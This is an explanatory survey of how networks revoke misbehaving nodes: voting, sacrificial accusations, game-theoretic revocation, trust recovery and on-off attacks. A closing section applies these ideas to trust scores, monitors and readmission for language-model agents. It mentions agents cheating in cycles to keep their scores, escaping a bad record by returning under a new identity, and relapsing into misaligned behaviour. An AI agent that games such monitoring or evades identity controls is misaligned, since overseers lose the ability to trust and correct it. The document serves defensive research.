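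An accuser's weight is 1 minus the share of its own neighbours that have accused it. The suspect's score is the sum of its accusers' weights divided by the number of its neighbours. Cars ignore the suspect if its score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5.

Suppose a car has ten neighbours and six accuse it. If nobody has accused the six, each has a weight of 1, the score is 0.6 and the other cars ignore the suspect. If three of the six have each been accused by four of their own ten neighbours, those three have a weight of 0.6. The score falls to (3 + 1.8) / 10 = 0.48, and the suspect stays. Only cars within range of both the suspect and the car calculating the score count as neighbours, since others could not have seen the behaviour or reported it.

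Raya and colleagues simulated one attacker on a freeway, in a city and in a mixed area, and averaged 50 runs for each result. They measured the share of cars that had enough accusations to ignore the attacker before its first false message reached them. In the city and mixed settings, this share was low in sparse traffic and levelled off at 80% to 90% as traffic became denser. At high densities, the remaining cars needed less than two seconds to collect enough accusations. Two cars that pass each other at 100 kilometres per hour are in contact for about 11 seconds, so the protocol is fast enough to be useful. But the simulations left out the time a car takes to detect misbehaviour, and with only one attacker they could not test collusion.

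Once the authority decides to act, it orders the tamper-resistant unit that holds the car's keys to erase them. If the attacker blocks the order, the authority gets no acknowledgement and broadcasts a compressed list of revoked certificates. The compressed list matches every revoked certificate but sometimes also matches an honest one, which is then wrongly excluded. According to the paper's formula, a 20-kilobyte list of 10,000 certificates would match about one honest certificate in 2,000, and a list of 20,000 in the same space would match about one in 30.

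### When attackers outvote a neighbourhood

Raya and colleagues calculated what share of a neighbourhood colluding attackers need to evict honest cars. If the attackers accuse every honest car and nobody accuses them, an honest car's score equals the attackers' share, *x*, so they need more than half. If the honest cars accuse them in return, each attacker's weight falls to *x* and an honest car's score falls to *x*², so the attackers need about 71%.

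The weighting also helps attackers, which the calculation leaves out. If three attackers in a neighbourhood of ten accuse all seven honest cars, each honest car's weight falls to about 0.7. When the seven accuse an attacker, its score is only about 7 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.49, which is too low to evict it, although the attackers cannot evict anyone either. By the same formula, any group that makes up more than about 29% of a neighbourhood can protect itself in this way.

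When a fixed number of votes is enough to remove a node, as in the sensor networks, a much smaller group can take over. Suppose three votes remove a node, and 24 honest nodes stand in four groups of six, with each group out of range of the others. The network is small enough for every node to carry a vote against every other. An attacker controls three nodes that can move.

The three drive up to the first group, connect, collect the unlocking codes as any newcomer would, and vote against all six members. They then do the same at the other three groups, which removes all 24 honest nodes, although the three make up only a ninth of the network. If they could not move, they would have 18 usable votes and could remove only the six nodes around them. The reports on failed votes do not stop them, because their votes succeed.

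Moore and colleagues cite this attack as the reason nodes under Chan's scheme must not move after deployment. Under LEAVE, three attackers would fail against the same group. Each honest node has five honest neighbours and three hostile ones, so its score is 3/8, and it would take six attackers to get above 0.5. However, honest witnesses also need a majority to remove an offender. If only three of its eight neighbours notice the offender, a scheme with a threshold of three votes removes it, but LEAVE does not.

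A local majority of attackers also does less lasting harm under LEAVE, because an eviction ends when the cars drive apart. Raya and colleagues rejected schemes that let a passing group of cars revoke a certificate, because they considered this an unacceptable breach of security. But the attackers' signed accusations still reach the authority, which has to judge them, and the paper does not say how.

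### Re-election and buddy lists

Moore and colleagues reversed the vote with a re-election scheme, in which each node must collect approvals in every period to stay in the network. The node needs a new access token each period, and its voters hold the pieces. If at least *k* voters send their pieces when asked, the node rebuilds the token and shows it to its neighbours, who can verify it. A voter that distrusts the node deletes a few periods' pieces as a temporary punishment, or all of its pieces to make its vote permanent. An attacker who later captures that voter cannot recover the deleted pieces.

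Under re-election, five liars must refuse approval to remove an honest node that has ten voters and needs six approvals, whereas three are enough under the earlier voting rule. But six accomplices can keep an offender in the network indefinitely. An honest node can also lose its place without any accusation if enough of its voters break down or move away.

Rebuilding secrets is hard for the cheapest devices, so Moore and colleagues also propose "buddy lists". In each period, every node broadcasts a list of the neighbours it approves of, signed with a key that it reveals in the next period. Nodes compare the lists to decide which neighbours to deal with. A cautious node might drop a neighbour as soon as one other node has, which lets a single liar turn it against an honest neighbour. A relaxed node might keep any neighbour that two others still support, so two accomplices can protect an offender.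 A network can mix the two kinds of node so that one liar or one pair of accomplices does not sway every node.

The table compares overhead in an example network of 1,024 nodes, each with 64 potential voters. The owner loads enough material for six sessions or periods. Five votes remove a node, or five approvals keep it. The counts follow from the overhead formulas of Moore and colleagues.

| | Voting a node out | Re-election | Buddy lists |
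|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded values per node | about 3,070, plus those for checking removal orders | about 780 | none |
| Messages when nobody misbehaves | none | 7 per node per period | 1 per node per period |
| Messages to remove a node | 5 local votes and 1 network-wide order | none | none |
| When removal takes effect | after the vote | after the current period | after the current period |

Re-election takes less memory because voters do not have to prove to one another that their votes are genuine. Three quarters of the values in the first column are such proofs. But six voting sessions may last years if nodes rarely misbehave, while re-election uses up one set of pieces every period. With these numbers, re-election loses its memory advantage at roughly 25 periods, which is about a day if each period lasts an hour. Longer periods save memory but let an offender stay longer.

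Re-election uses about 7,000 messages per period in this network, even if every node is honest. Removing one node by vote takes about 1,000 transmissions, because every node repeats the removal order once, plus the local votes. Voting therefore uses fewer messages unless attackers are so common that the network removes several nodes in each period. Buddy lists need far fewer messages than re-election with tokens, but Moore and colleagues expect them to work less well where many nodes move or some have few neighbours.

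### How vehicles report misbehaviour today

Current vehicle standards have adopted central reporting, which was only the last step of LEAVE. In Europe, the telecommunications standards body ETSI published *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* in January 2026. Under this standard, vehicles and roadside units look for misbehaviour locally and send reports to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which compares reports from different senders and decides how to react. A report may contain only observations that the sender can tie directly to particular services and their messages. If the evidence justifies it, the authority can have the offender's certificates revoked or blacklist the offender.

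ETSI published an earlier edition of the standard in 2023, three years before this one, and followed it with *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024), for checking that products follow the standard. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a report format and describes a system-wide service for managing misbehaviour. "V2X" means communication between a vehicle and anything around it. ETSI's published data format incorporates a module from the SAE standard.

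Neither standard's scope includes eviction by neighbouring cars, as in LEAVE, whether through a vote or a joint decision to ignore a car. Manufacturers may build features that the standards don't describe, and a car could still ignore a sender that its own detector has flagged.

Central reporting makes it harder for a local majority to expel honest cars, because the authority can compare the majority's reports with reports from elsewhere. It still leaves a delay between the first false message and the authority's response, which LEAVE was designed to cover. European rules for central reporting are also unfinished. ETSI notes that the policy governing these vehicles' certificates leaves the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release.

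## Accusations that also remove the accuser

Voting protects honest members from a single liar, but it makes the team wait for several witnesses. An offender can avoid removal by misbehaving only where one or two neighbours can detect it. A single accuser could act much faster if its teammates had a reason to believe it. *Suicide for the Common Good* (Clulow and Moore, 2006) proposed to supply that reason by requiring the accuser to give up its own place in the network.

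In a method called suicide revocation, a node A that detects node M misbehaving signs and broadcasts a note that names them both. Every node that receives the note checks the signature, blacklists A and M, and deletes any keys it shares with them. A has to sign with a key that no other node holds. If all the nodes signed with one group key, a malicious node could forge a note in A's name and remove two honest nodes without being removed itself.

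The method needs only one honest witness and one message, which each node checks once. Signing uses a lot of a small device's energy, but this hardly matters to an accuser that is about to leave the network. Nodes can also move freely, unlike in Chan and colleagues' voting scheme.

### One honest node for each offender

A liar can use this method only once, because an accusation also removes the accuser. The three malicious nodes that voted out 24 honest ones in the earlier example could remove only three with it.

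A true accusation removes one honest node, just as a false one does. Suppose 50 of a network's 1,000 nodes are malicious. If honest nodes detect and accuse all 50, the network also loses 50 honest nodes. If the malicious nodes act first and each accuses an honest node, the network again loses 50 of each. Attackers therefore don't remove more honest nodes by lying, but they can choose which ones.

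That choice matters when some nodes are more valuable than others, for example because they link two parts of the network. Moore and colleagues warn that even an unsophisticated attacker could do great damage by sacrificing low-value nodes to remove valuable ones. Clulow and Moore therefore require nodes to have similar value, so that a tiny sensor cannot remove a base station. They also suggest sending replacements to any area where nodes have sacrificed themselves, since a series of sacrifices probably means that an enemy is active there.

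A network could instead require two accusers for each removal and remove both of them as well. The 50 malicious nodes could then remove only 25 honest ones, but removing all 50 malicious nodes would mean losing 100 honest ones.

A does not need to sacrifice itself if M has signed proof of its own guilt, because A can broadcast the proof and stay. Sacrifice is suited to evidence that convinces only A, such as a message authenticated with a key that A and M share. An attacker without that key cannot use such a message to trick A into accusing an honest M.

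Weaker evidence is dangerous because each mistaken accusation removes two honest nodes, the accuser and the accused. In a network of 50 nodes, 25 mistaken accusations would be enough to remove every node, and the watchdog of Marti and colleagues made more than 25 false reports in an average run.

### Baiting the accusers

The exchange is one for one only if a single node accuses each offender. Moore and colleagues describe a "flypaper attack", in which a malicious node misbehaves so openly that many neighbours accuse it at once. If the network acted on every accusation, it could lose all of a single offender's neighbours.

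A base station can prevent duplicate notes by accepting one and discarding the rest. Without a base station, each node waits for a random time before sending its note and cancels it if it hears another node's note first. Two nodes may still send notes before hearing each other's, so each note carries a timestamp. The other nodes wait until all the notes have had time to arrive, then act only on the earliest. Longer random waits make duplicates rarer but let the offender stay longer.

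In a "trolling" attack, the same offender appears in several places, for example because accomplices use its identity. The earliest-timestamp rule still works, provided the notes can cross the whole network before the nodes act on them. If the attacker shows a different identity in each place, the network needs a separate defence against false identities.

The rule fails when an attacker can divide the network. If the network is split into four parts, an offender that misbehaves in each part can cause the removal of four honest nodes, because no part receives the notes sent in the others. Once the parts reconnect, the nodes can compare the notes they received and readmit every accuser except the first. Moore and colleagues call this "resurrection". It is possible only if the nodes have kept both the notes and the accusers' keys.

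An attacker might also provoke duplicate notes just to waste the network's energy. Moore and colleagues measured this in a simulated network of 1,000 nodes with about 60 neighbours each, averaging ten runs. A node relayed a note if it was the first to arrive or had the earliest timestamp so far. With one note, every node made one broadcast and one signature check.

Two simultaneous notes increased the workload by about 50%, as one would expect if half the nodes received the later note first and had to handle both. Most further notes, up to a total of ten, added less work than the one before. The researchers concluded that the threat was smaller than they had feared, but they measured only workload, not how many honest nodes a divided network would lose.

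### When the accuser is unsure

A node may have good reason to suspect a neighbour without being certain. Moore and colleagues suggest that it keep a running total of its suspicions and accuse the neighbour once the total reaches 1. If the node twice sees behaviour that it considers 70% likely to be malicious, the total is 1.4, so the node sends a note accusing the neighbour.

Adding probabilities in this way can be misleading. Five observations at 20% each also reach the threshold, but if they are independent, there is a 33% chance that all five were innocent. Old suspicions must also expire, as votes do in the scheme of Chan and colleagues, or honest nodes will eventually reach the threshold.

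A node could also accuse at random instead of keeping a total, so that a single observation at 70% certainty gives a 70% chance of an accusation. Under either rule, it acts alone and ignores what its neighbours have seen. Moore and colleagues therefore propose a "suicide pact", in which several nodes publish how sure they are and decide together whether to remove the suspect. If they decide to remove it, a weighted draw that everyone can verify selects which of them is sacrificed. The more certain a node claims to be, the more likely it is to be chosen, which should discourage exaggeration. But the pact brings back some of the waiting that the method was meant to avoid.

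### Stinger: a limited sacrifice for cars

Permanent removal is too harsh for cars that depend on one another's safety warnings. *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya et al., 2008) presents a milder version called Stinger. A car that detects an offender broadcasts a "sting", and cars that receive it temporarily ignore warnings from both the accuser and the accused. Both cars can still receive warnings from others, so the accuser's driver loses little.

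Stings stay local because cars on different roads may have no radio connection. Other cars may have to sting the offender again as it drives into new areas, so one offender can cause several honest cars to be silenced. Each car honours only the first sting it receives against a given offender, so it never ignores two honest accusers for the same offence.

A car may also sting more than once. If each car could sting only once, an attacker could drive quickly along a motorway, misbehaving as it went, and use up the accusation of every honest car it passed. However, the accuser's current neighbours already ignore it, so another car has to warn them if a second offender arrives.

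This freedom weakens the limit on liars, because a malicious car can send a new sting wherever it goes. In the worst case, it persuades every honest car to ignore one honest neighbour, so it can have many victims rather than one. The effect is temporary, though, and each liar can make a given car ignore only one neighbour.

### Stinger compared with LEAVE

Moore, Raya and colleagues compared Stinger with LEAVE, in which cars ignore a suspect once enough neighbours have accused it. They simulated 150 cars travelling at 60 kilometres per hour in a city area 2.4 kilometres square. Each run lasted 200 seconds, during which stings did not expire. Cars could transmit up to 300 metres. A car counted as vulnerable while it was within range of an offender it had not yet blocked.

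The table shows the average time that cars were vulnerable to a single offender when they did not rebroadcast stings. With neither protocol, the average was 29.8 seconds.

| Distance at which cars can detect the offender | LEAVE | Stinger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 2.9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 200 metres | 11.4 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| 100 metres | 25.8 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

Stinger was faster in every condition tested. Its advantage in seconds was greatest when cars could detect an offender only at close range, probably because LEAVE then had to wait for several cars to come near enough.

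LEAVE coped much better than Stinger with mistakes. When each car had a 5% chance of making a false accusation per minute of contact, cars using Stinger ignored 12% of their good neighbours on average. This rose to 18% if each sting was rebroadcast once. Even a 10% chance caused no problems for LEAVE, because several cars rarely made the same mistake. This result depends on independent errors. If a software fault misled every car in the same way, they could all vote against the same honest neighbour.

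The researchers then gave an attacker control of 15 of the 150 cars. When these cars only spread false traffic information, Stinger without rebroadcasts made cars ignore 2.8% of their good neighbours. When the attacker's cars also stung honest cars, the share rose to 21.2%. But the honest cars were vulnerable for less time, since each false sting was also an instruction to ignore the car that sent it.

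False votes under LEAVE had no effect in the same test, but the attackers did not coordinate their votes. The researchers did not simulate a group that moves and votes together, because they thought it would clearly win every vote. LEAVE therefore resists uncoordinated attackers better than Stinger does, but Stinger limits the damage from a coordinated group.

Denser traffic made LEAVE slower and greatly increased the number of messages each car had to process, but it made Stinger slightly faster. The slowdown surprised the researchers. It may have happened because LEAVE's threshold is a share of a car's neighbours, so more witnesses have to accuse the offender when more cars are nearby.

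The paper ends by proposing a hybrid in which cars use LEAVE while its delay is acceptable and switch to Stinger when they need to act faster. The other cars can still vote after a sting, and the accuser can participate again if enough of them confirm the accusation. The researchers did not test the hybrid, and each car would need to estimate how much delay is safe.

### The revocation game

The schemes described so far assume that honest nodes follow their instructions even when this requires a sacrifice. Drivers who own their cars might prefer to leave the sacrifice to someone else. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) uses game theory to work out what selfish owners would do in networks where nodes meet only briefly.

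The players are the honest nodes that have detected an attacker. They move one at a time in random order, and each sees the earlier moves. A player can abstain, vote, or sacrifice itself. Either a single sacrifice or a fixed number of votes removes the attacker.

The researchers measure losses in pseudonyms, the temporary certified identities that cars change regularly to avoid being tracked. A car loses nothing by abstaining, a fraction of a pseudonym by voting, and one whole pseudonym by sacrificing itself. Sacrifice is therefore much milder here than in the original proposal, because the car can continue under its next identity. If the attacker stays, every player also suffers the harm it causes.

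Suppose there are three players, two votes remove the attacker, a vote costs 0.1, and an attacker who stays costs each player 0.5. The solution starts with the last move:

1. If player 3 finds one vote already cast, it votes, because 0.1 is less than 0.5. If it finds none, its vote would achieve nothing and a sacrifice would cost 1, so it abstains.
2. If player 1 has abstained, player 2 votes, because it knows that player 3 will then complete the removal. If player 1 has voted, player 2 abstains and leaves the second vote to player 3.
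3. Player 1 knows that the others will remove the attacker if it abstains, so it abstains and pays nothing.

The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing its move at any point, given how the others would respond. The same method gives the other rows of the table below. In the last two rows, the harm grows with each move the attacker survives, and it grows without limit if nobody ever removes the attacker.

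| Harm to each player | Moves, in order | Costs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05 | abstain, abstain, abstain | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | abstain, vote, vote | 0, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Fixed at 2 | abstain, abstain, sacrifice | 0, 0, 1 |
| Grows by 0.2 per move | vote, vote | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Grows by 1.5 per move | sacrifice | 1, 0, 0 |

When the harm from an attack is fixed, selfish players leave the attacker's removal to whoever moves last. With a fixed harm of 2, player 3 has to give up a whole pseudonym, although two votes would have reduced the players' payoffs by only 0.2 in total. This can also fail because the last players may drive out of range before their turn. When Raya and colleagues simulated the game with fixed harm, the cars removed no attackers.

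Growing harm gives players a reason to act early. In the fourth row, player 1 loses 0.3 if it votes, 0.1 from the vote itself and 0.2 from the harm done before player 2 completes the removal. If player 1 abstained, player 2 would abstain too, and player 1 would lose 0.4 to harm before player 3 sacrificed itself.

### How many votes to require

The researchers also calculated the best number of votes to require for removing a node. If removal takes *n* votes, an attacker can do harm for about *n* moves. But a higher threshold also limits abuse, because *M* colluding attackers can vote out at most *M*/*n* honest nodes. The total harm is therefore *n* + *M*/*n*, which is lowest when *n* is the square root of *M*. The threshold cannot exceed the number of nodes able to vote.

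With nine attackers, the best threshold is three votes, which gives a total harm of 3 + 9/3 = 6. Requiring one vote would give 10, and requiring five would give 6.8. In this formula, one more move of delay counts the same as one more honest node lost, so a network where delay is less serious should require more votes.

Raya and colleagues built these rules into a protocol called RevoGame, in which each car estimates the numbers itself and then chooses its move. They tested it with 303 simulated cars in Manhattan, of which 5% to 30% were attackers that tried to expel honest cars. RevoGame removed attackers about as effectively as a protocol that used only sacrifices, and it removed fewer honest cars. A fixed threshold of five votes was slower, and it protected honest cars better when there were few attackers but worse when there were many.

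RevoGame usually set its threshold at a single vote, because few attackers and witnesses were near any one car. One car could therefore expel another without being removed itself. Moore and colleagues had called it foolish to let such an accusation remove a car permanently, but RevoGame's expulsions were local and temporary, and a central authority could overrule them.

Raya and colleagues also found that many honest cars could be expelled if detectors misjudged 1% of honest messages, so they set the error rate at 0.01%. They left the study of attackers who act strategically to future work.

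### Whether members put the team first

Suicide revocation assumes that honest nodes value the network above their own membership. Clulow and Moore considered this reasonable when one owner deploys all the nodes, as with sensors on a battlefield, but not in a file-sharing network of privately owned computers. A news report circulated in 2007 on the Information Security News mailing list similarly said that one company would have to own or control a network of ordinary PCs to avoid disputes.

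Sacrificing the accuser suits members that share an owner and are also easy to spare, such as cheap sensors scattered in large numbers. In *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network*, Jormakka and Jormakka reject the method for a network linking command posts and brigade headquarters, because the soldier who made the accusation would lose communications and be unable to carry out his tasks. They propose instead that a soldier who suspects a member meet another in person, usually one of higher rank, so that the two can exclude the suspect together.

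Where members are selfish, a team can reward them for accusing offenders. Reidt, Srivatsa and Balfe (2009), in *The fable of the bees*, analysed such incentives for networks in which a sacrifice is the only way to remove an offender. Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues (2011), in *OREN*, added voting as an option. They also had the players move simultaneously, because cars may lose contact before they can see one another's moves. If a removal succeeds, a central authority later gives new certificates to those who voted or sacrificed themselves, as a reward.

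Rewards may not be enough if accusers risk retaliation. In one version of the game, the reward exactly offsets what an accuser loses by sacrificing itself, and voting is not worthwhile. No node accuses the offender if the expected loss from retaliation is at least as high as the harm from letting the offender stay. Bilogrevic and colleagues set this expected loss equal to the malicious share of the neighbourhood and the harm at 0.5 certificates, so every node abstains once half the nodes are malicious.

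Their solution reduces the loss from a sacrifice for nodes with a good record, measured by how many certificates they have available for accusations. With their settings and no risk of retaliation, a node with ten certificates loses 1.25 by making a sacrifice and gets a reward of 1. Its net loss of 0.25 is less than the 0.5 it would lose if the offender stayed, so it accuses. A node with five certificates would lose about 1.9, so it abstains.

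The team can therefore rely on its best-placed member to act out of self-interest. But a malicious node that has built up a good record loses just as little by making a false accusation, so the authority must still investigate afterwards, withhold undeserved rewards and punish liars.

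## Restoring nodes that were wrongly accused

Sacrificing the accuser limits how many nodes a lying node can remove, but it does not restore the node it falsely accused. Two schemes from 2013 still act on a single accusation, because that is fast, but add ways to reverse its effects.

### Separate lists for accuser and accused

*Cluster-Based Certificate Revocation with Vindication Capability for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Liu, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2013) divides a network into clusters, each made up of a head and the ordinary members within its radio range. A certification authority issues every node's certificate and keeps a blacklist and a warning list. Nodes on the blacklist have lost their certificates and can no longer take part. Nodes on the warning list can still communicate but cannot accuse other nodes.

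Suppose node B accuses node M. The authority checks that B has a valid certificate, puts M on the blacklist and B on the warning list, and broadcasts both lists. B can then no longer accuse other nodes, but it stays in the network, whereas suicide revocation would remove it. If several neighbours accuse M, only the first accuser goes on the warning list.

If M is honest, its cluster head can clear it. When the head sees M on the blacklist but has detected no attack by M, it sends the authority a recovery message. The authority then moves M to the warning list and puts the head there too. The head therefore loses its right to accuse, whether it is dishonest and clearing an accomplice or honest and clearing an innocent member.

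Liu and colleagues assume that heads detect every attack by their members, so the method treats a head's failure to see an attack as proof that there was none. Marti and colleagues showed with their watchdog that overhearing is much less reliable, so a real head might clear some guilty nodes.

### Releasing truthful accusers

Every true accusation puts the honest node that made it on the warning list, so the network can run out of nodes able to accuse. With 100 nodes per square kilometre and a radio range of 250 metres, an attacker has about 20 nodes within range. If only a tenth of all nodes can still accuse, the paper's formula gives a 14% chance that none of them is within range of a particular attacker.

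The authority therefore keeps counting accusations against M for a set time after removing it. If the count reaches a threshold *K*, the authority concludes that M was an attacker and gives B back its right to accuse. Otherwise B stays on the warning list. The neighbours still vote, but only after M is excluded, so a slow vote delays only B's release.

The table shows the effect of *K* for a node with 15 neighbours, each with a 30% chance of being a liar. The figures follow from Liu and colleagues' formulas.

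| Accusations required (*K*) | Chance of releasing a truthful accuser | Chance of releasing a liar |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 8 | 95% | 5% |
| 12 | 30% | under 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues proved that the gap between the two chances is widest when *K* is half the number of neighbours, if each neighbour is more likely to be truthful than to lie. But the formulas treat neighbours as independent. If eight of the 15 belonged to one colluding group, they could release their own liars every time. The paper also gives a release rule only for accusers, so it is unclear how a framed node or its cluster head regains the right to accuse.

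The researchers simulated nodes moving at 1 to 10 metres per second in a square kilometre, allowed ten seconds for counting accusations, and averaged the results of 50 runs. Networks of 100 nodes included 5 to 20 malicious nodes that could make false accusations, and the same number of attackers. The warning list contained about as many nodes as there were malicious nodes, and almost all the malicious nodes were on it.

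In a network with 50 legitimate nodes, the scheme removed attackers faster than a voting scheme did. An earlier version that never released accusers slowed down as the number of attackers grew, because it ran short of nodes that could accuse them. The new version took no more than 50 seconds, even with 50 attackers.

Release decisions were completely accurate when there were few malicious nodes. They became less accurate as the number of malicious nodes grew, because enough of them sometimes gathered in one place to accuse the same honest node. The model assumes that honest nodes recognise attacks correctly, so these results provide little evidence of how well the scheme handles honest mistakes.

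### Zigzag: staking trust on an accusation

*Zigzag* (Chen, Patankar and colleagues, 2013) uses a trust score between 0 and 1 instead of two lists. It is designed for military networks in which an authority, such as a commander, is online only occasionally. The authority gives a node with a low score keys only for less secret messages, so the node can still do some work.

When node A accuses node B, both lose the same amount of trust:

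β × (A's trust) × (B's trust).

A chooses β, between 0 and 1, according to how serious the attack appears. When the authority next comes online, it collects evidence from other nodes and judges the accusation. If it upholds the accusation, A gets its loss back plus a fraction γ of that loss as a bonus, and B's score stays low. If it rejects the accusation, B gets its loss back and A does not.

In the table, an honest node accuses the same offender once per round, and a liar accuses the same honest victim once per round. All four nodes start with a score of 0.8, β is 0.5, γ is 0.1, and the authority always judges correctly. Where a cell has two scores, the second is from after the authority's review.

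| Round | Honest accuser | Offender | Liar | Liar's victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48, then 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48, then 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63, then 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.61, then 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.73, then 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.68, then 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.79, then 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.73, then 0.80 |

Before the first review, all four nodes have the same score, so the scores alone cannot show who lied. The review separates the liar from the others. Later lies do less damage, because a liar with little trust has little to stake. The first lie lowers the victim's score by 0.32 until the review, and the fourth lowers it by only 0.07. After two more rounds, the liar's score would be below 0.05, the level at which Chen and colleagues count a node as revoked.

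A node that accuses a real offender gains only a bonus if the authority agrees, but loses its whole stake if the authority wrongly disagrees. With γ at 0.1, the accuser gains on average only if the authority recognises offenders more than about 91% of the time. With γ at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 67%. However, γ has to stay below 1, or two malicious nodes could increase their combined trust by accusing each other.

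In the researchers' tests, the authority was almost always right about nodes that dropped more than 70% of packets but much less accurate about those that dropped fewer. Malicious nodes did the most damage over time when they dropped only about 20%.

A coordinated attack also disabled many honest nodes in the first couple of rounds. The malicious nodes accused one honest node until its trust was almost gone, then moved on to another. The authority's reviews later restored the victims, and the attackers' trust approached zero after a few rounds. The damage such a group can do therefore depends heavily on how soon the authority comes online.

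Chen and colleagues also compared Zigzag with a scheme that reduces the trust of both the accuser and the accused to zero after one accusation. They simulated 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, with error rates of 5% for the nodes' detectors and 20% for the authority. In three rounds, malicious nodes' average trust fell to 0.05 under Zigzag and to almost zero under the harsher scheme. Honest nodes kept far more trust under Zigzag, because each mistaken accusation removed only part of their score.

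### Watching a suspect for longer

A node may drop packets only because the network around it is congested. Fan and Gong (2008), in *Key Revocation Based on Dirichlet Multinomial Model for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, argue that it is better to gather more evidence before revoking such a node's key. In their scheme, a trusted party sorts behaviour into good, suspicious and malicious before deployment. A node stops communicating with a suspicious peer but keeps watching it and collecting reports about it.

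Each node estimates how likely a peer is to behave in each of these ways. In the paper's simulations, a node suspends a peer if the estimate for suspicious behaviour reaches 30%, and revokes the peer's key if the estimate for malicious behaviour reaches 20%. With these settings, a peer with ten good actions on record loses its key after three malicious actions. Five suspicious actions would instead only suspend it, and two more good actions would then restore it.

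As with OCEAN's second chance, a returning node does not start with a clean record. The observer lowers its suspicion threshold for that node, so it reacts sooner to another lapse. After the node has switched between good and suspicious a fixed number of times, the observer revokes its key, and the node needs a new one from the trusted party.

Fan and Gong simulated 100 nodes. Of these, 10% misbehaved by accident for a while, another 10% went from suspicious to malicious behaviour, and a further 10% to 30% were malicious from the start and spread false reports. An honest node suspended and later readmitted a peer that had misbehaved by accident, and it revoked the keys of real offenders. These results come from one honest node's view of a few sampled peers. Fan and Gong write that other honest nodes reached similar views, but give no error rate for the whole network.

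The approach works only if at least one node keeps sending packets through the suspect. Each node decides for itself whether to suspend another, so a suspended node can often still show the others that it behaves well. If every node suspends it at once, it has no packets to forward and cannot show this.

### The on-off attack

An attacker can exploit any process a team uses to restore wrongly accused members. In an on-off attack, a member behaves well until others trust it, cheats, and then behaves well again until its trust score recovers. Research on attacks against trust scores goes back at least to *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006).

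Chae, Dipippo and Sun (2012), in *Predictability trust for Wireless Sensor Networks*, explain why nodes need a way to regain trust. Unreliable radio links occasionally make honest nodes appear to misbehave, which would cause false alarms if those nodes could not recover. But existing schemes could not distinguish these errors from an on-off attack. The researchers proposed a method for telling them apart and later simulated a version of it in a sensor network, in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015).

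Much depends on the speed of forgetting. Suppose a member's score moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each good action and towards 0 after each bad one, and the team excludes members whose scores fall below 0.5. An attacker cheats until one more bad action would take its score below 0.5, then behaves well until the score is back at 0.9.

| | Fast forgetting (10% both ways) | Slow forgetting (1% both ways) | Uneven (10% down, 1% up) |
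|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions an honest member needs to go from 0.5 to 0.9 | 16 | 161 | 161 |
| Bad actions the attacker can take in each cycle | 5 | 58 | 5 |
| Share of the attacker's actions that are bad | 25% | 27% | 3% |

Fast forgetting lets an honest member recover quickly from a fault, but the attacker can also cheat again sooner. Slow forgetting makes both wait longer, but the attacker can cheat 58 times in a row on the strength of its old reputation. The attacker cheats about a quarter of the time in both cases. Only the uneven rule reduces that share substantially, which is a good reason to make trust fall faster than it recovers. However, honest members then take a long time to recover from each mistaken penalty.

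*AgentCap* (2026), a system that controls what language-model agents may do, uses an even more lopsided rule. An agent starts with a score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its score after each anomalous outcome. A normal outcome restores 1% of the gap between its score and 1. After two anomalies in a row, the agent loses permission to write, and after three, the system puts it in a sandbox with no permissions. An agent at 0.8 needs 79 normal outcomes to recover from one anomaly, so an attacker that always waits to return to 0.8 can cheat only once in 80 outcomes.

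The rule heavily penalizes an honest agent whose monitor is unreliable. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the agent's outcomes and the agent kept working, its score would average about 0.39, roughly the score of a new agent after two anomalies in a row.

Slow recovery also gives an agent more reason to return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market in which an agent that has misbehaved can either keep its identity and bad record or start again without them. Under AgentCap's settings, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.27 would need 129 normal outcomes to reach 0.8, the score a newcomer starts with. A team that restores trust slowly therefore needs to control identities or put newcomers on probation.

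Making penalties larger than rewards may not be enough if a long history protects an agent's score. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory for AI agents, generally subtracts more for bad signals than it adds for good ones, but each new signal counts for less as an agent's history grows. By its formula, the system blocks a new agent from writing after 27 flagged items, while an agent with full trust and 1,000 earlier signals could write about 290 before being blocked.

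### Readmitting language-model agents

There is very little research on whether a language-model team can safely readmit an agent after a repair or a clean test. Some systems only remove agents. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) expels an agent if monitors flag more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries, and *DynaTrust* (2026) replaces a suspect with a fresh copy without the suspect's memory.

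Other systems let an agent recover through its score. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) recalculates permissions at every step, so an agent can regain one as soon as its trust is high enough. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate system in which a flagged agent goes through a cooldown before it can recover its influence. The researchers tested the system against on-off attackers, but their main results measure the whole system's accuracy, so they do not show how well the recovery rule works.

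Tests before readmission are more common for software. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method that replaces a generated function only after the new version passes its caller's tests. It is harder to know how long to test an agent. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), honest agents that had fallen under attackers' influence returned to their earlier behaviour within nine rounds after the attackers were removed. They relapsed in all four runs between rounds 48 and 56, so every group would have passed a clean test of 40 rounds. No relapses occurred when the attackers were replaced or neutralised, but those runs ended after 55 or 60 rounds, so any later relapses would have been missed.

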